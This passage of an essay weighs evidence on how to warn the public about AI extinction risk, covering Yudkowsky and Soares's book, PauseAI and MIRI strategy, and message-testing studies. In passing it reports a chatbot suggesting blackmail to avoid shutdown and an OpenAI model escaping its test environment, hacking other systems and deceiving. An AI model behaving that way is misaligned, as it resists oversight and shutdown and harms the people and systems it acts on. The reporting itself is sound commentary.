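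The title is less hopeless than it sounds because it begins with "if". Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but they think governments can still prevent that. They call for an immediate international halt, and MIRI's online companion to the book includes a draft treaty. The last two chapters are titled "Shut It Down" and "Where There's Life, There's Hope". The book ends with hope, but mainly for survival rather than for the benefits that PauseAI expects from safe AI.

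PauseAI still welcomed the book. Its newsletter told supporters that the book could "ignite public awareness" of the danger and that the coming weeks might be the biggest moment for the subject since the 2023 open letter. PauseAI arranged events in several countries, including an unofficial launch party in London with ControlAI. The title expresses much more certainty than PauseAI allows its volunteers to express, but the group apparently saw no conflict in promoting the book. In the same newsletter, PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its call for a pause because some people thought it implied a short wait.

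### From "Death with Dignity" to a treaty

Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had sounded much closer to despair. In April 2022 he announced on the forum LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was sincere. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises Yudkowsky's argument that humanity is very likely doomed, because making advanced AI safe is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. On this view, people should try to maximise the log odds of survival by thinking of their work as dying with dignity.

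The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Every doubling of the odds counts equally on this scale, so raising humanity's chance from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. A researcher who expects to fail can therefore still count a tiny improvement as an achievement.

Ladish found this way of thinking "demotivating and depressing", even if the first two claims were true. The alternative in his title comes from card games, where a losing player works out which cards could still win and plays as if they will turn up. People with either attitude would work hard despite the same poor odds, but those who took Ladish's would picture winning rather than losing. One reader wrote that Yudkowsky's post had brought them to tears.

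Yudkowsky wrote that post for people who already worried about AI, but MIRI then turned to a wider audience. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) said its top priority was now public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time but more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to stop for a very long time. MIRI's subsequent communications strategy aimed to persuade major powers to shut down the most advanced AI development "before it is too late". In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) presented a sample treaty, which its staff had written to show that a global halt is possible. A year after the book came out, MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

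MIRI's view of the danger has hardly softened, but the organization now calls for a treaty. That protects it from a common complaint about frightening messages, which is that they don't tell people what to do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, made this complaint about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by 2030. The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose only partly meets the need for efficacy, because readers may believe that a treaty would work without seeing how they personally could help to bring one about.

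### Soares's argument for courage

Soares made the case for blunt warnings in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay he wrote shortly before the book came out. He argues that listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if activists seem ashamed of it, but are more likely to take it seriously if activists present it as a serious worry that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share.

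Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the danger one actually fears, which doesn't require aggression. An activist can do this politely and tell a senator that they needn't agree. Soares considers it cowardly for someone who fears superintelligence to talk only about terrorists making bioweapons, or for someone who thinks the danger is large to say only that a small chance of disaster deserves attention. One commenter who rejects the book's title still accepted this advice. People who think the risk is lower can say without embarrassment that the threat is real and that society should do more about it.

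Some of Soares's evidence comes from private meetings. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest warning they gave was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that might begin within three years. The story shows that activists can underestimate a politician, but it isn't evidence that bluntness persuades anyone, because this official was already convinced.

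The other evidence is the praise for the book. Soares recalls approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Most people with a distant personal connection to him or Yudkowsky, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also endorsed it. Famous strangers mostly did not reply, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised it privately, but none would do so in public.

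Five out of seven is impressive for a book with that title. But Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask, and a person can call a book important without wanting a treaty. For this reason, one commenter found the argument only "moderately convincing" and asked for proper research into which rhetoric works on which audience.

### The dispute over a failed law

Soares's main example of excessive caution is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction and to ask for tougher rules. The legislature instead weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought that annual reports were too mild a demand to come from people who expected extinction, so politicians mistook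 the bill for an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors.

Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. His friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what Washington would accept, but was still not sure that a bolder bill would have done better in 2023.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in the comments that a tougher bill would have been easier to attack, and that officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023, and that blunt activists deserved some of the credit for the change since. He recalled thinking at the time that an explicit bill would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. If he remembers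 correctly, he was recommending that the drafters risk losing a modest law for the sake of a more honest argument, and someone who thought that law useful, as Shlegeris did, could reasonably reject the advice.

Shlegeris did persuade Soares on a smaller point. The essay originally recommended sharing concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". Shlegeris said that people feel insulted when a speaker treats a disputed belief as obvious, and Soares rewrote the sentence.

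The essay *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* supports Soares on one point, arguing that rules passed for other reasons can make it harder to pass rules that would prevent extinction. But it also warns blunt activists that a government told about a dangerous technology may race to acquire it. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, gave some reason for this worry after reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI wipes out most of humanity. When an interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares took this as a good sign, since Vance was discussing the real problem, but some of Soares's friends took it as a bad one.

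Another commenter, speaking for people who put the risk nearer 25%, said they could not honestly just call for AI development to stop, because a movement to stop it might make things worse. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists, who helped remove the Shah but did not get the government they wanted. People who agree with the warning may therefore still hesitate to call for a halt.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted activists to go much further. He argued that those who won't call AI developers evil look as if they don't believe their own warnings. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI and was one of the people Miller hoped to shame, replied that he had ordered the book and was willing to talk to people who disagreed with him, but that comparisons with Nazis made him less inclined to. Soares ruled that the character of AI company staff was off topic.

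### A reader asks for victories

A biomedicine graduate who had followed the subject since 2023 raised a different problem in a comment on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. The graduate admired people who spoke frankly, but thought ordinary listeners lose interest once they decide they can't influence anything. A PauseAI volunteer replied that there was plenty to do. Despite being "very bad at grassroots organizing", the volunteer had started a local chapter and had some effect on their federal representative's office.

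The reader said this missed the point, because people have watched many protests fail and further dire warnings leave them depressed or dismissive. The reader thought activists should publicise their victories at least as hard as they "beat the drum of doom". They should start with lost jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power, and bring up extinction once people have some momentum.

Another PauseAI member had once believed much the same. They had expected people who joined for other reasons to come to worry about extinction, just as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral arguments. They changed their mind after about a year at PauseAI's global organisation. The organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material and got no response. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention.

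The member now wants PauseAI to put the threat of extinction "front-and-centre" in everything it does, even when an event is about a smaller issue. At a protest over Google DeepMind's broken safety commitments, for example, the signs, speeches and a comic sketch all gave extinction as a major reason to care. The reader said the reply had moved them slightly away from their original view.

The member's account carries some weight because they had wanted the other approach to work, but they admitted they didn't know why it had failed. Posts in a large Facebook group may recruit few people whatever the topic, and artists who want to protect their work may see little use in a pause on future models. The member also didn't say how a post about extinction would have done in the same group. Stop AI, by contrast, attracted many members with concerns about everyday harms. Controlled tests of everyday-harms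 messages are better evidence than either group's recruiting.

The member said only that the everyday-harms campaigns had not produced any victories. PauseAI did claim a victory that summer, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Its volunteers were among the people who had contacted senators about the ban. It is hard to know how much they contributed to such a large majority, but the vote gave PauseAI a hopeful story to tell its supporters about something they had done.

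### Ruthenis and the wrong audience

Seven months before the book came out, Ruthenis (2025) complained in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* that activists were warning the wrong people. He distinguished persuasion, which changes what people believe, from framing, which changes how much weight they give to different beliefs. He argued that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and works best the first time. If it fails, the listener knows more than before and is harder to persuade again.

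Ruthenis thought that AI researchers, American officials and keen users of X had already heard the arguments and made up their minds, so further papers and posts would achieve almost nothing. Most of the public had not heard the arguments, and many people didn't even know that engineers cannot fully explain how their own AI systems work.

Ruthenis wanted a blunt message for the public. He thought people would easily understand that greedy companies might get everyone killed, and he asked for more articles like the one Yudkowsky had written for Time magazine. He objected to jargon. He also objected to protests held before the public knew what they were about, because someone's first impression of the subject might then be "those crazy fringe protestors". He reserved the hopeful message for researchers and technology enthusiasts. Activists could tell this audience that they also wanted immortality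 and a future among the stars, but that the current kind of AI was a "sucker's game" that would not get anyone there. He expected most attempts at this to go badly.

The book follows much of his advice, since it is short and written for the general public. But if the first attempt at persuasion matters most, its title is risky, because a person who laughs at it may be harder to reach later with a milder warning.

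Some replies disputed his view of who could still change their mind. One commenter said AI researchers revise their opinions all the time as new systems provide new evidence. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such dangers, said some online interviews reach millions of people. In the group's research, a leading AI professor speaking in a trusted news outlet seemed to work best. That suggests activists should think about who delivers a warning as well as how gloomy it is.

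The longest argument was about protests. An organiser of the San Francisco protests, which then drew 25 to 40 people, said that small protests were the only way to get big ones and that Ruthenis had no evidence the small ones would backfire. Another commenter had joined mass protests against a railway project in Stuttgart and remembered no long run of small ones beforehand. A third replied that the region already had a strong environmental movement to build on. Ruthenis conceded that his intuition might be wrong and asked for evidence that small protests help, but commenters offered little.

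A PauseAI volunteer suggested that he hand out leaflets in a busy street and see for himself. The volunteer expected a quarter to a half of passers-by to be open to talk of extinction, and most of the others to pay more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. The volunteer expected the strongest opposition to come from people who think social change is impossible. If that is right, activists will encounter more despair about politics than disbelief about AI, and a blunter warning would do little to reduce that despair.

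### Certainty and attention

Two reviewers of the book focused on how certain its authors are. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that he asked MIRI why he should give it a grant when other groups had more talent or more famous spokespeople. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander writes that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. Clarity is useful in a campaign, but people who share his doubts can't honestly repeat MIRI's slogan.

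The Guardian's reviewer, whom Currier quotes, pointed out that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but added that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

Soares had hoped that politicians, journalists and neighbours might be taking the danger of extinction seriously by the end of 2025. That December, MIRI (2025) reported that millions of people had watched interviews with him or Yudkowsky and that the book's ideas were increasingly part of public discussion, but that much remained to be done. Others saw less progress. In 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced an interview with Soares by saying, "Collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world."

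In autumn 2026, MIRI declared that the global conversation had begun. It linked this to Coxon's resignation, calls from AI companies' leaders and staff for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. This fits Shlegeris's view that events do more than rhetoric, although the book may have prepared some people to take those events seriously.

### The Harvard survey

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about the book at Harvard to about 180 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments as well as drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The survey was answered by 129 people beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin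 and Soares could match 89 who did both.

The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. This sounds like a bigger change than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The average, which Kestin and Soares also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

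Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing. Ruthenis's account of persuasion would roughly predict this pattern, since the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have been better able to weigh counterarguments, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing may understand human values better. But only two experts moved down, too few to show a trend. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just heard a striking argument may have underestimated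 how much they already knew.

People also became more confident in their estimates, by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

The audience was very unusual. Its median estimate was 50% before Soares spoke, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The researchers were not asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People who find the book's title ridiculous or unbearable probably stayed at home, so the survey cannot show how the general public would react or how many people such a title puts off. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, including anyone who left early in annoyance.

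The survey also had no control group of similar people who heard a different talk or none, so nobody can separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of Kestin's questions, the discussion with the audience, or a wish to agree with the speaker. Anonymous answers should have reduced the effect of that wish. The survey can't test the central claim of Soares's essay either, because a more cautious speaker might have moved the newcomers just as far, or further.

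Soares had an interest in the result because he was studying the effect of his own talk, but he and Kestin acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt pressure to agree. They asked the second set of questions on the same evening, so it is unclear whether the higher estimates lasted. They did not ask whether people felt hopeful or meant to do anything about the danger.

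## Experiments on which AI warnings move people

The people who heard Soares speak at Harvard had chosen to attend an evening talk on human extinction. Other researchers have tested warnings on people with no special interest in the subject, most of them paid members of online survey panels. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used such a test to argue that activists should lead with jobs and children instead of extinction. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to care more about AI. They accept that AI could wipe out humanity, but think that three years of prominent warnings about it have failed to produce a mass movement.

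### Eighteen messages on six themes

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores zero.

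| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Best | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second, with little difference between its three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often worst than best | People aged 35 to 44 |
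| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth |

Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Their detailed results are a little less uniform, though it did not do well in any group. It came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among the youngest adults.

The scores only compare the messages with each other. Each time people chose a best message, they also chose a worst one, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would make people more willing to act. The test had no comparison group that saw no warnings, so it cannot show that talk of extinction makes anyone less willing to act.

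Three messages are also a small sample of what activists could say about extinction. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, a first-person line about a chatbot therapist. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style, and that messages about jobs and children did well whatever the style. Better wording alone probably wouldn't make warnings about extinction do as well as warnings about jobs.

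All six themes were harms, and none was a better future that people could bring about, so the result is not evidence that hopeful messages work. Within the two winning themes, messages that stressed the risk did better than those that appealed to consensus or told an emotional story. The most successful messages were therefore about everyday harms and rather gloomy in tone.

Jobs may also be a weaker basis for a campaign than the scores suggest. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Matthew Hall's general strike would need workers to see the problem as shared.

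### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people so anxious that they defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and dismissing the reminder. On this account, a slogan like "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention, but most then dismiss it.

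The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, which few people would guess. Someone without a feel for this will find it hard to believe that recursive self-improvement could turn today's chatbots into a superintelligence within a few years.

The third is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember and engage with information they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the nearest images most people have come from films such as *The Terminator*. By contrast, a parent can easily imagine losing a child. People also judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so one widely reported death can make a danger seem more common than it is.

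Trippenbach and colleagues cite Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the danger, signed by leading scientists and executives, but were rare even then. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. These increases could reflect the volume of news coverage more than readers' psychology, and Trippenbach and colleagues call search data a limited guide.

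They also admit that no experiment has shown these three mechanisms at work in warnings about AI. The second does not clearly favour warnings about jobs over warnings about extinction, because people who underestimate how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how many jobs it will take. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, is a problem for the other two, since it showed viewers mass death and still influenced opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, a visible AI disaster could make warnings of extinction much more effective.

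Personal relevance may matter less than the third barrier implies. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking. In the survey, 43% were more worried about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more worried about themselves. But people who say in a survey that they worry about society can still ignore a message that has nothing to do with them.

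### What people say worries them

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) on their worries about AI. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), says that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the foundation said its research showed that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI.

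A risk can rank last and still worry many people. Trippenbach and colleagues write that around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and cite the foundation's survey as one of the sources. About as many worry about unemployment. The gap between the top and bottom of such a ranking may be small, or people may react differently to "loss of control" and "extinction".

Other surveys with different questions produce different rankings. Travis M. gave people 16 possible concerns, and they worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, with jobs fourth. Superintelligence was in the middle of the list, though the average person was still at least "somewhat" concerned about it. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 330 people chosen to resemble the American population and found that the public feared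 AI getting out of control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, people rated "replacement" and "extinction" highest among reasons not to develop advanced AI. The institute campaigns against superintelligence. Its question prompted people to think about the most advanced systems, where extinction is an obvious answer, while a question about AI in general is more likely to make them think of the chatbot on their phone.

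In Travis M.'s survey, people who were more concerned than average about one of the 16 problems were likely to be more concerned about all the others. The audiences for messages about jobs and about superintelligence may therefore overlap a good deal.

### Two groups that might act

The foundation also used its survey to look for people who might campaign. The survey asked 15 questions, each with a slider between two opposing statements. A statistical program sorted people with similar answers into 20 groups, and researchers then picked five that combined worry about AI with a habit of civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues focus on two of those five.

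"Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones, and think about AI mainly in terms of their own work. They are twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do. The paper estimates that there are 31.2 million "World Guardians". They are wealthier, slightly older and socially progressive, and they vote, sign petitions and follow the news. They feel fairly secure in their own jobs but worry about future generations, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in war. They are the most likely of all the groups to want more regulation.

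A message about jobs suits the first group. The second group does not quite fit the idea that people engage only with what affects them personally, and it might be more open than most to a warning about extinction. The message test does not settle how either group would respond, because it took place four months later and Trippenbach and colleagues describe its results by age, sex, parenthood and vote, not by these groups.

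### Where everyday worries could lead

Activists who fear extinction need to know what a campaign about jobs or children would achieve. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over a suicide linked to a chatbot could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would also help against more powerful systems. They compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

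They concede that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots or content warnings, which might calm the public without making superintelligence any safer. Even complete success would fall well short of a pause. PauseAI could use the resulting audits as a step towards its goal, but Stop AI, which thinks nobody can make AGI safe, would gain much less from them.

### Whether extinction crowds out nearer harms

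Some critics of gloomy messages fear that talk of extinction makes people forget the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi publicly registered their predictions before each experiment.

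The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in how they were written. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

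Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The exposure was limited, and the effects were small, at 6% or 7% of the scale's range.

The results for immediate harms were less consistent. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the critics feared. But they also thought those harms were more likely, by 0.36 points. After a correction for testing many hypotheses at once, the 0.42-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance and the 0.36-point difference clearly missed it. In the larger third experiment, both effects were close to zero. People in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than extinction.

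*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, points out that experiments on individuals' worries leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funders and regulators from other concerns. A person can worry about several problems at once, but a foundation has to divide its money among them.

Hoes and Gilardi agree with Trippenbach and colleagues that the public cares more about immediate harms, but the two studies have different implications for activists. The message test made people choose between themes, while the experiments suggest that people who hear about extinction still worry about jobs and misinformation. The experimental result is encouraging for PauseAI, which wants its spokespeople to start with familiar AI and move on to the larger danger, although none of the groups read a message that combined the two.

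### Fear against hope

Johanna Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, provides the most direct comparison of gloomy and hopeful messages. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a version of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. One version focused on the danger, one highlighted promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article.

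The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. The share who called the risk "extremely low" fell to a third of its level in the group that read nothing, and the share who called it "extremely high" rose from 2% to 9%. These results suggest that most people don't respond to talk of extinction by dismissing it. Readers did find the frightening article less credible, and some may have dismissed it, but fear affected their estimates more than doubt did.

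All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one produced the highest average support, but the differences between the three could have been due to chance. Its readers had more faith that regulation would work, and Roniger found that this belief was an important reason for supporting regulation. The frightening article worked best at raising support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for a pause was higher among people who felt afraid and lower among those who felt hopeful.

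That last result is weaker evidence against PauseAI's hopeful approach than it seems, because Roniger's hopeful article was not the kind of message PauseAI or Hall had in mind. It told readers about promising work to reduce the risk, from which they may reasonably conclude that a pause is unnecessary. A hopeful message that a pause is achievable and needs the reader's help might have the opposite effect.

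Roniger also asked whether people intended to read more about the risks or talk about them in the next six months. The frightening and hopeful articles both increased these intentions slightly compared with no article. Strong feelings, whether of fear or hope, seemed to strengthen them.

These findings call for caution, as Roniger says. The experiment used only one article for each tone, and Roniger wrote all three, so they may have differed in other ways that affected readers. Asking readers how they felt only partly solves this problem, because people who frighten easily may differ in other ways from those who don't. Roniger also tested many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes it more likely that some of the results are flukes. The questions came from 2023 polls, and the public has since seen far more capable AI.

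Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment in 2026 comparing gloomy and hopeful AI messages. The nearest recent evidence is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups in July and August. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Engagious tested scripts that began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to catastrophe and ended with proposed regulations.

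In July the script backed its warning of catastrophe with quotes from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, Engagious had replaced the quotes with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. The later stages of the argument no longer struck them as scaremongering.

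Engagious concludes that people find a catastrophe plausible once they hear about a real incident. That fits what Trippenbach and colleagues say about familiar examples, and it suggests that activists could keep talking about extinction if they tied it to real incidents. But the August script also included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument about AI making people stupid. Because there were several changes and no random assignment, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the incident.

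Engagious also played the participants an optimistic script from the other side of the debate, and they did not believe its promises of longer lives, more food and a richer economy. PauseAI makes similar promises about AI once it is safe, and might meet the same disbelief. Some liberals also doubted that governments would enforce new rules competently. A campaign that offers regulation as its hopeful alternative would have to address that doubt.

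### Different arguments for the same danger

Two smaller experiments compared arguments for taking the danger seriously. Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts: a summary of experts' warnings, an explanation of instrumental convergence, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story in which humans gradually lose control. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned. The story had the largest average effect and the explanation of instrumental convergence the smallest, but with so few readers the difference could easily have been due to chance.

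Wilson concludes that changing people's minds is very feasible. The 79% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Wilson had no comparison group and asked people outright how the text had affected them. Many would say "more concerned" out of politeness. A fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

Field tried something similar on the AI experts in the 2025 survey, randomly assigning each to read one of four texts. These were a piece by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; and a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. No text had a clearly larger effect than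 the others, though the experts found Russell's the most convincing.

Field suggests that experts have settled views that a short text cannot shift. That may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only a large difference. Their comments give some idea of why the texts failed. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to forecasts that simply extended a line on a graph. A dramatic story may help persuade the public, as Wilson's results hint, but annoy researchers.

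An earlier study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, found that Americans and Dutch people generally trust mainstream media more than YouTube channels. The same warning could therefore work better in a newspaper than in a paid video, whatever its tone.

### From worry to action

All these studies mainly measure what people think or say they would do, which can be far from how much they care about an issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

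That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in 13 of those who expected it. Among everyone else, about one in 18 made AI a priority. These fractions are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make surprisingly little difference to how people rank it. An activist who convinces people of the danger would still have to persuade most of them to make AI a priority.

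Actions and opinions can respond to different arguments. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two experiments in which people talked to an AI that argued for a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament. In the second, the conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign the real petition, but an argument's effect on opinions was uncorrelated with its effect on signing. Human activists talking about AI may get different results, but testing messages only by their effect on opinions could lead activists to choose the wrong one.

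Experiments also don't test whether a warning gets noticed, because they pay people to read it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, published one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in the research. It then reached 10 million views. A frightening title might do worse than others in a survey and still reach far more people, though watching a video takes much less commitment than joining a protest.

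An average can also hide the people a protest group most needs. Suppose a group shows each of two messages to 10,000 people and asks them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to join a protest. Suppose also that half of those who answer 10 turn up and nobody else does.

| | Jobs message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|
| Most readers | 9,960 answer 5 | 9,800 answer 3 |
| Keenest readers | 40 answer 10 | 200 answer 10 |
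| Average answer | 5.02 | 3.14 |
| People who turn up | 20 | 100 |

The jobs message does much better on average, but the extinction message brings five times as many people to the protest. Stop AI, which relied on a committed few, would be right to choose the extinction message. PauseAI US might prefer the jobs message, because members of Congress care about the thousands of voters who would never protest but might support a new law.

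Nobody knows whether real messages behave like this. Roniger's result hints that they might, because the frightening article more than quadrupled the share of people who saw the risk as extremely high, and activists probably come from that group. But the study measured fear of the risk, not willingness to protest, and a message about jobs or children might also appeal strongly to its own small group of readers.

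An activist group could test which warning draws more people to a demonstration by sending different invitations to randomly chosen parts of its mailing list and counting how many people each one brings. If one invitation brought 1 person in 1,000 and the other brought 2, the group would have to send each to about 23,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ControlAI's list of more than 200,000 is long enough, but ControlAI holds no demonstrations and would have to count something else, such as calls to lawmakers. The people on such a list already care about AI, so the result would be weak evidence about the general public, but they are also the people most likely to turn up.

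## What climate and health campaigns show about fear and hope

Few experiments have compared gloomy and hopeful messages about AI, but researchers have tested frightening messages about smoking, cancer and road accidents for decades. These messages, called fear appeals, try to change behaviour by describing a threat. More recently, researchers have tested warnings about climate change, which is a closer parallel to AI because nobody can deal with it alone.

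### How a frightening message is supposed to work

Matthew Hall's remark that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down" resembles a theory called the extended parallel process model. The communication scholar Kim Witte published it in 1992 to explain why some frightening campaigns succeed and others fail.

According to the model, someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the harm would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (their susceptibility). If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they are able to take it (self-efficacy).

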